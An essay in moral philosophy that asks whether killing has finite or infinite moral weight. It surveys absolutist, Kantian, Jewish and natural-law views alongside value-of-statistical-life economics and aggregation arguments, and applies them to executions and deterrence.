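# Whether Human Life Has Finite or Infinite Moral Weight, and What Follows for Executions

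## What it means to weigh a killing

In moral philosophy, the weight of a killing is how heavily the wrong of killing a person counts against other goods, especially other lives. The weight is finite if enough of some other good can exceed it, and infinite if no amount of any other good can. Some philosophers hold that no benefit can outweigh a killing, others that its weight is very large but finite, and others that a life can be compared with ordinary goods such as money or health. The disagreement matters for capital punishment because an execution is a deliberate killing, and some of its defenders argue that executions save lives by deterring murder.

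People often say that human life has infinite value. They may mean that it is infinitely good that a person lives, that the reason to save a person outweighs every other kind of reason, or that killing a person is infinitely wrong. One of these claims can be true when another is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), a parent can save either her own child or two others. Two children's lives are presumably worth more than one, yet most people think she may save her own child. So the strength of a person's reason to save someone does not depend only on how good it is that the other person lives.

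The wrong of killing is also distinct from the badness of death. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will hit five others. Five people die either way, and the reason to save each group is equally strong. Still, the bystander clearly must not turn the trolley. Turning it would kill five people, while leaving it alone would let five die, and the moral difference must come from something other than the badness of the deaths.

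### Outcomes, acts and constraints

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcome is. Utilitarianism, its most familiar form, measures outcomes by happiness or welfare, but other forms can also count things such as a fair distribution. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the better outcome. In the standard example, a surgeon could save five patients dying of organ failure by killing one healthy patient and using that patient's organs. If the operation has no other effects that matter, a plain consequentialist has to approve of it, though almost everyone else is appalled.

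The deontologist can explain the reaction with a constraint, which is a moral rule against a certain kind of act, such as killing, even when the act would prevent more acts of the same kind. *Consequentializing Constraints*, by Portmore, is more specific and says that a constraint forbids the act even when it would stop two or more other people from each doing something morally comparable. Sometimes a constraint gives way to consequences, and "override" can mean either the point at which this happens or the reason it happens. An absolute prohibition is a constraint that no benefit, however large, can override.

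A constraint against killing can't forbid every choice that results in a death. Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, argued that an absolute prohibition on bringing about an innocent person's death would be incoherent, because sometimes an innocent person will die whatever anyone does. A doctor with two dying patients and medicine for only one would have no permissible choice. The prohibition has to concern what people do to each other, which philosophers have tried to define in different ways.

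Many people draw a moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Someone who drowns a baby kills it, while someone who walks past a baby lying face down in a puddle only fails to save it. In 1975, James Rachels attacked the moral importance of this distinction with a story about Smith and Jones. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

 

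Warren Quinn thought the distinction was about how much it takes to justify an act. He illustrated this with a case retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The police need less reason than an ordinary citizen does to enter a home without permission, yet a police break-in with no good reason is, if anything, worse than a citizen's. A claim about the weight of a killing is likewise a claim about how much justification it needs. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so comparing them can't show how much each would have needed.

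Others draw the line between intending a death and foreseeing it. Under the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, one may never kill an innocent person as an end or as a means, but may sometimes act knowing that a death will follow as a side effect. The doctrine can permit bombing a munitions factory even though civilians nearby will die, but not bombing the civilians to damage the enemy's morale. This distinction differs from the one between doing and allowing. A driver who accidentally hits and kills a pedestrian does not intend the death, while someone who lets a child drown to inherit the child's fortune intends a death that he only allows.

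The distinction is also hard to apply. Nagel imagines an air attack on a village of a hundred people, about twenty of whom are guerrillas. The attackers can describe the villagers' deaths as a side effect of bombing the area where the guerrillas are, while a critic can describe killing everyone there as the means of killing the guerrillas. Because of such puzzles, Nagel turned to a simpler distinction, between what a person does to others and what merely happens to them as a result of her actions.

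### One killing, n lives saved

Suppose the only way to save n people is to kill one other person. This is a simple life-for-life trade-off, a choice in which each option is expected to save some lives and lose others.

If the killing has a finite weight of k lives, it is permissible when the number of lives it saves, n, exceeds k. At k = 1, the killing counts for no more than the death it causes, so the surgeon may operate if doing so would save at least two patients. At k = 100, he may operate only if it would save at least 101.

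Threshold deontology is the view that a constraint holds until breaking it would prevent enough harm. With a threshold of 100 lives, it gives the same answer in this case as k = 100, but the two views diverge when the number of people killed changes. Weights add up, so at k = 100 killing two people is justified only if it saves more than 200. A fixed threshold doesn't rise with the number killed, so on the version of the view where only consequences count beyond the threshold, killing two people to save 150 is permissible. The reasoning also differs, because below the threshold the constraint rules out the killing without any weighing of the 40 or 60 people who will die. It is notoriously difficult to say where the threshold should be and why.

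Lexical priority is a ranking in which one consideration always comes first and others only break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second. Here the agent compares options by the number of people she kills, and only then by the number who die without her killing them. Killing one person to save n others scores (1, 0), and refusing scores (0, n). Refusing ranks higher because its first number is lower, so she must refuse even if n is a million. Saving more people matters only between options with equally many killings, as when she can rescue either three people or eight without killing anyone.

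An absolute prohibition can also work by excluding killing from the options, so that nobody weighs it. Nagel understood absolutism this way. The absolutist tries to do as much good as possible with the acts that remain. He wrote that many people feel something has already gone wrong when certain measures are even considered, before anyone judges that the benefits are large enough.

Lexical priority and removal give the same answer in the case of the n people, but different answers when every option is a killing. Philippa Foot described a trolley driver who must run over either one person or five. On a lexical ranking he should kill the one, which agrees with Foot's verdict that steering towards the one is not wrong. Removal rules out every killing, so it leaves him no permissible option.

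In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney borrows a model that assigns a utility of minus infinity to the result of any absolutely prohibited act. Five killings then score the same as one, so the model gives the driver no reason to prefer the smaller number. Tarsney warns against taking the infinity too literally, since a Kantian's reason for not lying isn't that lies contain an infinite quantity of something bad.

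### Why infinite value does not yield a prohibition

Even if every human death is infinitely bad, it doesn't follow that nobody may ever kill, because in a life-for-life trade-off there are deaths on both sides. If the badness is literally infinite, the two sides tie, so the comparison rules out neither option. Suppose instead that deaths have lexical priority over other goods, so that no amount of money or pleasure makes up for one. Each life still counts as exactly one against another life, so this ranking makes it better for a surgeon to kill one patient to save five.

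Assigning infinite weight to killings instead of deaths does not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* has a case in which W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can prevent this only by killing B. Suppose every killing has weight k, whoever commits it. The total is k if A kills B and 3k if A refuses, so A should kill B whether k is ten or a billion. Giving killings lexical priority over everything else does not change this result, because both options involve killings.

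The American philosopher Robert Nozick called this sort of view a "utilitarianism of rights", a phrase quoted in *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011). On this view, violations of rights matter instead of happiness, and everyone must keep the total of those violations as low as possible. Nozick rejected it, holding that A must not kill B even though one death may in some sense be less bad than three.

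To get that result, the extra weight has to fall on each person's own killings. A rule of this kind is agent-relative, meaning that it gives different people different aims. A's aim is that A does not kill, and W's is that W does not. For A, killing B has weight k, while the three killings by W count only as three deaths. A may kill B if k is less than three, and never if k is infinite. Nagel writes that absolutism requires people to "avoid murder at all costs", not to prevent it at all costs.

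Many philosophers find this paradoxical. If killings are so bad, more of them must be worse than fewer, yet the rule has A stand by while W kills three people. One way out is to deny that wrongs to different people add up, on the ground that nobody suffers the total. But if wrongs don't add up, it is hard to see why harms should, and if harms don't, five deaths are no worse than one and there is no reason to save the larger group. Few deontologists accept that. Nozick answered that if A were allowed to use B to protect other people's rights, then neither B nor anyone else would be inviolable. That explains what a constraint protects, but deontologists are still trying to explain how numbers can matter so much in rescues and so little in killings.

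Agent-relative rules can still take the form of rankings of outcomes, through a method philosophers call "consequentializing". James Dreier, quoted by Brown, describes the method as taking whatever a theory objects to in an act and counting it as a bad feature of the outcome. An absolute rule against breaking promises becomes a ranking in which a broken promise has lexically prior negative weight. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can stop two other people from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Because Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his word and they break theirs, though a bystander need not share that preference.

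Brown proved that a single ranking shared by everyone cannot account for constraints. If A and W are each offered a choice between a possible world in which only A violates a right and another in which only W does, A ought to pick the second and W the first. No single ranking puts each world above the other, so the rankings have to differ from person to person. Brown doubts that a theory with so many rankings still counts as consequentialism. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* (2022) proposes instead that agents assess outcomes in the first person and that constraints fit within an agent-neutral theory.

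How a moral theory weighs a killing depends less on the theory's label than on whether it ranks killing among the available options. A deontologist who accepts a ranking of her own can sensibly say how many lives would justify her in killing someone, even if her answer is that no number would. An absolutist who excludes killing from the options to be ranked will refuse the question.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, held that the limits on what people may do to one another also limit what they may do through a state. In an execution, officials intentionally kill someone. But if executions deter murder, a state that refuses to execute leaves some people to be murdered. Does such a state have a duty not to kill whatever murderers do, or must it also answer for the murders it could have deterred?

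## The case for an absolute ban on killing

Absolutists hold that a state may never carry out certain killings, however many murders they would prevent. Their reasons come from several traditions, many of which start from the idea that nothing can make up for the loss of a person.

### Dignity and price

Immanuel Kant gave this idea its best-known form in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. In the translation quoted in Specter of Reason's *Kant on Morality and Dignity* (2010), a thing with a price "can be replaced by something else as its equivalent", while a thing with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. The objects of ordinary wants and needs have a market price, but rational beings have dignity because they can give the moral law to themselves.

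Anything with a price can be exchanged for its equivalent, however high the price. If someone destroys a painting worth ten million pounds and pays the owner ten million pounds, the owner has lost nothing in monetary terms. The same would be true of a painting worth a billion, though the sum would be harder to pay. A person has no price, and nothing can replace her, not even another person. Parents who have another child after losing one do not get back the child they lost.

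A Kantian objects to the surgeon who kills one healthy patient to save five others because the surgeon reasons as if the five survivors more than replaced the one who died, though a being with dignity has no equivalent. But the lack of an equivalent doesn't by itself forbid the operation, since the five have no equivalents either, and sparing the one doesn't make up for losing them. The argument also needs a premise about how people may treat a being with dignity, and Kant's was that nobody may treat humanity merely as a means. The surgeon breaks that rule by using the healthy patient as a supply of organs, but not by failing to save the other five.

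Kant's readers disagree about whether dignity is a kind of value. *Glasgow's Conception of Kantian Humanity* explains it as "incomparably high worth". Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that it is a status people have because everyone's principles must be able to hold for them. The status reading suits an absolutist better because people respect a status by not violating it, whereas if something is valuable, there is usually a reason to save as much of it as possible. Neither reading settles who may be executed. Kant thought murderers should be, while the Vatican now cites "infinite dignity" in opposing executions.

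### One life and a whole world

In the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 CE, judges are to warn witnesses in capital trials that God created Adam alone to teach that whoever destroys one life has in effect destroyed a whole world, and whoever saves one life has in effect saved a whole world (Sanhedrin 4:5). Some versions say "one life in Israel". The warning adds that coins a person stamps from one mould are all alike, but God made everyone in Adam's mould and no two people are the same.

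Later Jewish writers turned the saying into a legal claim that life has infinite worth. Immanuel Jakobovits, a British chief rabbi who wrote on medical ethics, reasoned that any fraction of an infinite value is also infinite. By this reasoning, shortening a dying patient's life by a few hours is as wrong as shortening a healthy person's by seventy years.

When both sides of a choice have infinite worth, they tie, and in the Talmud, a collection of rabbinic debate, the rabbis decide such ties against killing. A man told the Babylonian rabbi Rava that the governor of his town had ordered him to kill someone or be killed himself. Rava answered that he must accept death, and asked why he thought his own blood was redder than the other man's. The rabbis applied a similar rule to groups. If attackers threaten to kill a whole party of travellers unless they hand over one of them to be killed, the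 travellers must all die rather than hand one over.

The rule has exceptions. If the attackers name a particular person, the travellers may give that person up, though the third-century rabbi Resh Lakish allowed this only when the person already deserved death. A bystander may kill a pursuer who is about to commit murder, if nothing less will stop him. During a dangerous labour, those attending may destroy the fetus to save the mother, but not once its head has emerged, because they would then be sacrificing one life for another.

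Biblical law also prescribes death for murder and many other offences, and the saying about a whole world comes from the procedure for a capital trial. But the rabbis were wary of executions. The Mishnah calls a court destructive if it executes one person in seven years, and one rabbi said one in seventy years. Rabbis Tarfon and Akiva said that if they had sat on the court, it would never have executed anyone. Simeon ben Gamaliel replied that they would have increased the number of murderers in Israel. So even people who believed that every life is worth a world disagreed about deterrence.

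### Goods that no scale can measure

Some Catholic philosophers in the natural law tradition, which derives morality from the basic goods of human life, have tried to show that the consequentialist's sum cannot be calculated. Shea notes that lists of these goods usually include life and health, knowledge, work and play, the appreciation of beauty, friendship and religion. According to the American philosopher Germain Grisez and the Australian legal philosopher John Finnis, basic goods are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured against each other on a common scale. They and their co-author Joseph Boyle said the same about different instances of a single good. A beach holiday and a mountain holiday each have an appeal that the other lacks, so neither contains more of everything that makes a holiday good.

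In *Toward a Consistent Natural-Law Ethics of Killing*, Grisez (1970) distinguished goods that people use from goods that are part of a person, such as life or a scientific discovery. "Goods for man can be priced; goods in man can only be prized," he wrote. If he is right, we can't justify killing one person to save five by arguing that the result would contain more good, because there is no such quantity to compare.

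If no scale compares one life with five, nobody can appeal to the greater good to justify killing or to oppose it, and a lifeguard can't appeal to it when she swims towards five people instead of one. The prohibition on killing has to come from a separate rule. *Does Finnis Get Natural Rights for Everyone* (1999) examines Finnis's rule, which is never to "choose directly against any basic value", in oneself or in anyone else. A killer breaks this rule, whatever good he hopes to do, because he chooses against his victim's life. The lifeguard doesn't break it by swimming towards the five, because she isn't choosing against the life of the swimmer she can't reach.

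Both steps are open to dispute within the tradition. Shea points out that natural law theorists disagree about incommensurability. *On the Morality of Choosing Directly Against Basic Goods* (2015) argues that a philosopher can accept the fundamental commitments of Grisez and Finnis's theory and still think it is sometimes permissible to choose directly against a basic good.

### Injustice and the victim

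In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued from the nature of justice instead of the value of life. She pointed out that many acts are unjust only in some circumstances. Taking a neighbour's machine is normally unjust, but perhaps not if blowing it up would divert a flood. She argued that other acts are unjust in themselves, such as having a court punish a man for something he clearly did not do. She thought no expected benefit could make that just, and that anyone who disputed this was only pretending not to know what "unjust" means.

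An opponent can agree that the punishment would be unjust but still ask whether people should sometimes act unjustly. Anscombe, a Catholic, believed that divine law forbids killing the innocent for any purpose. She thought modern philosophers had given up the idea of a divine lawgiver but kept the word "ought", which had lost its sense without one. For readers who don't believe in divine law, she offered Aristotle's idea that human beings need virtues such as justice to flourish. But she admitted that philosophers had no adequate account of flourishing, so that part of her case remained unfinished.

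Nagel looked for the reason in the relationship between the killer and the victim. He argued that hostile treatment of a person must be justified by something about that person. A soldier may fire at a man who is throwing grenades at him, but may not machine-gun the man's wife and children to distract him, even if that would stop him just as well.

Nagel suggests imagining what the agent could say to the victim. A rescuer can tell a passenger on a sinking ship that he has to leave her behind to save the others. A torturer can't tell his prisoners, in the same spirit, that he has to pull out their fingernails to get the names of their confederates. Nor could anyone have told the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender.

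A utilitarian would be willing to say these things, and would expect a reasonable victim to see the point. Nagel replies that this is a justification to the world at large, and that someone who does a terrible thing to a person owes an explanation to her in particular. He admits that the idea needs much more development. It is also hard to see why the rescuer passes the test, since his explanation too is about other people's needs, not about the woman he leaves behind. If he passes because he isn't attacking her, the test depends on the distinction it was meant to explain.

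### What the ban covers

A rule against murder is empty if "murder" just means wrongful killing. Catholic Bridge's *Moral Absolutes vs. Utilitarianism/Consequentialism/Proportionalism* explains that a moral absolute must identify the forbidden act without already calling it bad. In *War and Murder*, Anscombe (1961) met this condition by defining murder as the deliberate killing of the innocent, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, a definition that excludes many deaths.

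The ban does not cover deaths that the agent foresees but does not intend, such as those of civilians near a bombed munitions factory. Anscombe limited this exception in *Mr. Truman's Degree* (1956), a pamphlet against Oxford's decision to honour Harry Truman, the president who ordered the atomic bombing of Japan. She held that attackers must be as careful as they can, and that they commit murder if they are unscrupulous about the danger to innocent people.

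The definition also leaves out people who are not innocent. In war, "innocent" means roughly "not doing harm". In Nagel's example, a wicked hairdresser who supports the enemy's policies is innocent in this sense, but a conscript who drives a tank towards the other side with deep regret is not. Anscombe thought that, among people who can't defend themselves, the state could put to death only those it had found guilty of a crime. She did not think the state had to execute them, and said she had no prejudice in favour of the death penalty.

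The usual ban therefore forbids a state from executing someone it knows to be innocent, but permits it to execute a murderer. By 1964, according to Catholic Bridge's *Governmental Killing*, Grisez had become convinced that every intentional killing of a human being is wrong. He asked why, if protecting the community is enough to justify killing the guilty, it wouldn't also justify killing innocent people whose deaths would protect it. He thought that anyone who defended executions as a deterrent had already accepted that a good enough end justifies the means.

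Anscombe wanted a narrow ban partly because she thought a wider one did harm. In *War and Murder*, she argued that when pacifists teach that all killing is wicked, people who believe them but see no way to avoid killing altogether stop caring whom they kill.

People can also always obey a narrow ban. The doctor with too little medicine can't prevent every death, but she can always refrain from intentionally killing an innocent person. Even Foot's trolley driver, who must run over either one person or five, can steer towards the one without breaking the ban, since he doesn't aim at anyone's death. Anscombe thought absolute prohibitions would collapse without the distinction between intending a death and foreseeing it. If people were just as answerable for the foreseen results of refusing to act, someone who refused to kill one person and so let another die would be a murderer too, and people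 could only weigh one evil against another.

The distinction is open to abuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the legal scholar Leo Katz's word "avoision" for escaping a prohibition by finding another purpose for the same act. Anscombe, a Catholic, noted that some Catholics in the seventeenth century taught that a servant could hold the ladder for his criminal master, provided he was only trying to keep his job. She answered that people intend the means they choose, whatever they tell themselves. By that standard, a state that executes a man to deter murderers intends his death, because his death is its means of deterring them.

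### One innocent person against a million

Refraining from killing may always be possible, but it can have terrible results. After Anscombe read *Modern Moral Philosophy* to an Oxford society, the discussion turned to a government that must either have an innocent man tried, sentenced and executed or face a war fought with hydrogen bombs. Even if the war would kill a million people, an absolutist has to say that the government must refuse to execute him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Kantian response, because Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Many people think a theory that requires this must be false.

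Absolutists can reply that someone else would be responsible for the million deaths. Anscombe held that a person is responsible for the bad consequences of his bad actions, but not for the bad consequences of his good actions. She imagined a man with a child to support, who must either do something disgraceful or go to prison. If he goes to prison, the child loses his support, but he has not abandoned the child as he would have by simply refusing to pay. In the same way, a government that refuses to hang an innocent man does not murder the people its enemy bombs.

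That is a good answer to the charge of murder. But people can act wrongly without murdering anyone, as Jones did when he let his cousin drown in the bath, so the government may still be wrong to refuse. The reply is also weaker when nobody else would be to blame for the deaths, as when killing one person is the only way to stop an epidemic that would kill a million.

Critics also accuse absolutists of self-indulgence, because they seem to put an official's moral purity above a million lives. Nagel replies that killing someone can compromise a person's moral purity only if the killing is already wrong for some other reason, so the wish to stay pure can't be what makes it wrong. And if the official ought to kill the man, he loses no integrity by doing so. This answers the charge of self-indulgence, but it doesn't settle whether the official should sign the death warrant.

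Anscombe's most famous reply is that nobody should be calculating whether the results would justify killing an innocent person. She wrote that she did not want to argue with someone who thinks, before any emergency arises, that it is an open question whether to have an innocent person executed, because "he shows a corrupt mind". She was kinder to a person who has the thought during a real emergency, and called him normally tempted. In her view, the whole point of a strict prohibition is to stop people from being tempted by what they fear or hope will happen. She also thought that deciding what to do in imaginary emergencies makes people readier to accept similar acts when there is no emergency.

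Anscombe used Hiroshima as an example of how justifying killing by the lives it saves goes wrong. She accepted that the atomic bombs probably saved a huge number of lives, given the conditions at the time. But the Allies had helped to create those conditions by insisting on unconditional surrender and disregarding Japan's wish to negotiate. Nagel had a similar worry about Vietnam. He wrote that once officials allow themselves such calculations, speculation about future freedom and peace can ease their consciences about "a certain number of charred babies".

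This is a serious warning about governments, but it is partly a prediction about how people behave once they start to calculate, and evidence could show it is wrong. A utilitarian might accept it and want officials trained never to consider killing the innocent, yet still believe that killing one person would be right in the rare case where the calculation in its favor was correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Anscombe's refusal to discuss such cases as Kantian absolutism combined with impatience.

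Absolutists can also question the example. Anscombe found it strange to expect that giving in to men who made such a demand would prevent the war. She also objected that the story allows only two courses, compliance and open defiance. A real government might pretend to agree and then arrange for the victim to escape. In practice, hardly anyone could be sure that one death would save a million people, and readers told to assume it may not be able to.

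These are reasons to be slow to give up a moral theory over one extraordinary case. But absolutists readily use another extraordinary case, the surgeon who can kill a patient with no further effects, against consequentialists. A critic can also stipulate that the escape plan has failed and the enemy will keep its word, so that the absolutist has to say whether the innocent man should hang.

Nagel called his defence of absolutism "somewhat qualified" because he thought it might become impossible to keep to the prohibition when the reasons for breaking it were overwhelming and extremely certain. He still denied that the killing would be justified. A man who has promised to marry two people will wrong one of them whatever he does, but he got himself into that position. Nagel thought someone might end up in an equally bad position through no fault of his own. The official would then do wrong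 whether he had the man executed or let the million die.

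## The case that a life has finite value

Jakobovits reasoned that if a whole life has infinite value, so do its last few hours. By the same reasoning, if the last few hours have only finite value, so does the whole life, unless something besides its hours makes it valuable.

### A minute and ten years

In *Is Life of Infinite Value?*, the American bioethicist Dena Davis (2001) pointed out that a minute of life is worth less than ten years of the same life, other things being equal. Hardly anyone would dispute this, but if the minute had infinite value, the ten years could not be worth more. The minute's value must therefore be finite. An eighty-year life contains about 42 million minutes, and the sum of 42 million finite amounts is finite.

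A Kantian will say that this adds up the wrong thing. Dignity belongs to the person, who has all of it at every moment, so counting minutes cannot measure it. Someone who gives life lexical priority over money can also accept Davis's comparison, ranking ten years of life above a minute and a minute above any sum of money.

Lexical priority is harder to reconcile with another of Davis's claims, that people can and must compare stretches of life with other goods, such as saving resources for others. Suppose doctors could give a dying patient one more minute for a billion dollars, and nobody else's life depended on the money. Lexical priority would require them to spend it, and hardly anyone would agree. Davis adds that weighing life in this way need not turn it into a mere commodity. For example, a family can decline another week on a ventilator without treating the patient's life as something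 to be bought or sold.

### Small risks and limited budgets

Someone who drives across town for a better dinner accepts a tiny chance of dying to get it. If her life had infinite value, the expected loss from the trip would seem to be infinite, because even a millionth of an infinite loss is infinite. Some absolutists reject that multiplication, but anyone who accepts it must either forgo such trips or admit that their own life has finite value.

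People accept risks to other people's lives as well as their own, so a defender of infinite value could not answer simply that people may gamble with their own lives as they please. Marginal Revolution's *Headaches* (2006), a post on an economics blog, gives the example of coal miners. Everyone knows that some miners will die horribly, yet few people think they are morally required to give up electricity.

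The American philosopher Alastair Norcross makes the same point about roads in *Comparing Harms* (1997). He observes that a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year but make journeys slower. Most people don't think the country is obliged to impose one. Norcross asks readers who disagree whether they would also support a limit of 40, or 30, or a ban on private cars, and very few will go that far.

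Most people may be wrong about this. Some driving saves lives, since ambulances and food lorries need roads, so even a government that cared only about preventing deaths would keep some roads open. The argument therefore has to rest on cases where people gain only convenience. There are many such cases, and anyone who condemns them all is asking people to live very differently.

Public budgets raise a related problem. Suppose a health service can spend $100 million either on one patient's treatment or on vaccines that would save a hundred children. The children's lives are a good reason to limit spending on the patient. But because there are lives on both sides, the example doesn't show that a life can be compared with ordinary goods, and a believer in lexical priority would buy the vaccines. He could hardly ever justify paying for parks, music lessons or anything else that doesn't save lives,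 however, because there is nearly always another scan or crash barrier that would prevent or delay some death at enormous expense.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths and how much to spend on other things. Economists once tended to value a life by the earnings lost if the person died. In his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, the American economist Thomas Schelling asked instead what people would pay to reduce their own small risks of dying.

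Schelling was writing about statistical lives, which are lives expected to be lost somewhere in a population, though nobody can name the victims in advance. He thought the public would send in money for a six-year-old girl who needed an operation, but would barely notice if lower taxes made hospitals worse and a few more patients died.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* uses an example to explain the value of a statistical life. In it, each of 100,000 people says how much she would pay to lower her risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000, and the average answer is $100. If all of them get the reduction, one fewer of them will die that year on average, and together they would pay 100,000 × $100, or $10 million. That total is the value of one statistical life.

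The EPA stresses that this figure is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Most people who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death don't have $10 million to pay to avoid certain death. Many would also refuse to die tomorrow for $10 million or any other sum. Their refusal doesn't show that their lives have infinite value, because money is of little use to someone who is about to die.

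Economists usually estimate the value of a statistical life from wages. If workers need an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death, they value a statistical life at $10 million. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) lists 26 such estimates, 21 from wages and five from surveys. They range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million in 2022 dollars, and the agency's central figure is $10.7 million. The underlying studies were published between 1974 and 1991. EPA warns that many may contain considerable measurement error and that people's attitudes to risk and income may have changed since.

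The current figure in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. At that value, a $500 million road safety programme is worth its cost if it prevents 50 deaths, at $10 million each, but not if it prevents only 25 and has no other benefits. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the Department raises it as prices and real incomes rise. The figure measures how much money people will give up for safety, which depends partly on how much they have, so the 56% increase over thirteen years does not imply that American lives became more valuable.

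EPA has now stopped using its figure for some deaths from air pollution. In January 2026, in an analysis of a rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, which are linked to early death. Those benefits had made up most or all of the dollar benefits of many air regulations. EPA estimated net savings to turbine operators of $34 million to $87 million by 2032, at a 3% discount rate, but gave the change in pollution only in tons. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2026) found that the agency also left public health harms out of its dollar figures when it repealed tighter limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants.

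EPA's stated reason for dropping the old estimates was that they had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially about the effects of low levels of pollution, not that lives are beyond price. It says it will put a dollar value on lives again once it trusts the modelling. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the agency told critics that leaving out a dollar value is different from not valuing people's health. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* calls the agency's claims about the older methods unsubstantiated and notes that experts developed those methods over decades.

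Researchers outside the government still assign a dollar value to the deaths. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the agency's finished and proposed rollbacks of pollution and climate rules would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power plant rollback alone, it valued the lost health benefits at more than double the savings the agency claimed.

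A regulator has to weigh lives against money even if it never puts a dollar value on a life. If it rejects a $1 billion rule whose only benefit is to prevent 50 deaths, it has decided that $20 million is too much to spend on preventing one death.

### From headaches to a death

The figures so far compare a life with money. Norcross argues that small harms can also outweigh a life if enough people suffer them. He imagines a vast number of people with mild headaches that will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. Many people think that no number of headaches could justify the killing, but Norcross argues, through a series of small steps, that a consequentialist has to disagree.

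He starts with a sprained ankle, which is worse than a mild headache. It would still be absurd to prefer billions of people having headaches to one person spraining an ankle, so enough headaches are worse than one sprain. In the same way, enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle. He continues through worse injuries up to some severe mutilation, and claims that enough mutilations are worse than one death. He then relies on transitivity, the principle that when one harm is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first must also be worse than the third. It follows that some number of headaches is worse than a death.

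A critic would most naturally reject the last step in the chain by saying that one death is worse than any number of lesser injuries. Norcross replies that it would then be worse for one person to die than for everyone in the universe to be severely mutilated, and he doubts that anyone who thought about it seriously could believe that. A critic can reject an earlier step instead, but then one injury has to be worse than any number of slightly milder ones. It is hard to believe, for example, that one leg broken in three places is worse than any number of legs broken in two.

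Other critics reject transitivity. Norcross discusses an argument by the American philosopher Larry Temkin, who compares very long lives. Two years of torture are better than four years of slightly milder torture, which are better than eight years of something milder still. After about two dozen steps, the pain is only a hangnail's but lasts 32 million years. Each step seems right, yet most people would choose the hangnail over the two years of torture. Norcross thinks nobody should trust that preference, because nobody can imagine living for 32 million years. Two years is the same fraction of that life as 2.6 minutes is of an ordinary one.

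Giving up transitivity also makes some choices impossible to get right. In another of Norcross's examples, a trolley driver has three buttons, which will cause one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. Someone who gives up transitivity can think the broken legs are worse than the death, the headaches worse than the broken legs, and the death worse than the headaches. On that ranking, whichever button the driver presses, he should have pressed another.

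Carlson (2008) argues in *Aggregating harms* that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. Norcross also claims that for every misfortune short of the worst, there is a worse one that enough instances of the lesser one can outweigh. This claim is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't guarantee that a chain of such comparisons ever reaches death, just as the series ½, ¾, ⅞ keeps rising without ever reaching 1. Norcross can repair this by listing a finite series of injuries that ends in death, but then he has to defend every step.

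Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, gives a shorter version of the argument that avoids the list. He claims that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. He also claims that it is better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a moderate headache for a day. Many people would accept such a risk to get rid of their own headache, for example by driving to a chemist. He concludes that one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

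This version is harder to reject, because both comparisons are close to choices that people really make. But when five million people each take a risk to cure their own headaches, everyone at risk also stands to benefit, whereas a person who dies so that others feel better gets nothing. Anyone who thinks this difference matters can deny that the single death is better than the shared risk, even though more people die from the shared risk.

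### Why a finite value does not set a price for killing

The value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, is based on what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. Killing someone is a different kind of act, so a billionaire who kills a stranger can't settle the matter by paying the government that amount.

Suppose a factory owner in a town of 100,000 people offers every resident $150 a year to put up with pollution that gives each of them an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying that year. They all understand the offer and accept it. He pays $15 million, and on average one person dies. Now suppose he shoots one resident instead and divides the $15 million among the others. The cost and the expected number of deaths are the same, but the second plan is murder. The victim did not agree to it, he bore the whole risk himself, and the owner meant him to die, whereas under the first plan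 the owner would have been delighted if everyone had survived.

Unlike the people who get the factory's offer, people who breathe dirty air have usually not agreed to it, and nobody pays them. EPA notes that a benefit-cost test does not measure who gains and who loses, and that a policy passes if the winners could in principle compensate the losers, whether or not they do. But that compensation is impossible for people who die as a result of the policy.

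Norcross argues that faster roads are not so different from killing someone to cure headaches. Voting doesn't show that all the victims of faster roads consented, since only about 39% of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections, and children can't vote at all. Not all the victims chose the risk or benefited from it either, since some are pedestrians, and others die of air pollution without ever going near a car.

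Spreading the risk evenly doesn't make a killing acceptable either. Norcross imagines a law under which the state will execute two people chosen at random from the electoral roll. Every voter runs the same tiny risk, but the law is no better than one that names the two victims in advance.

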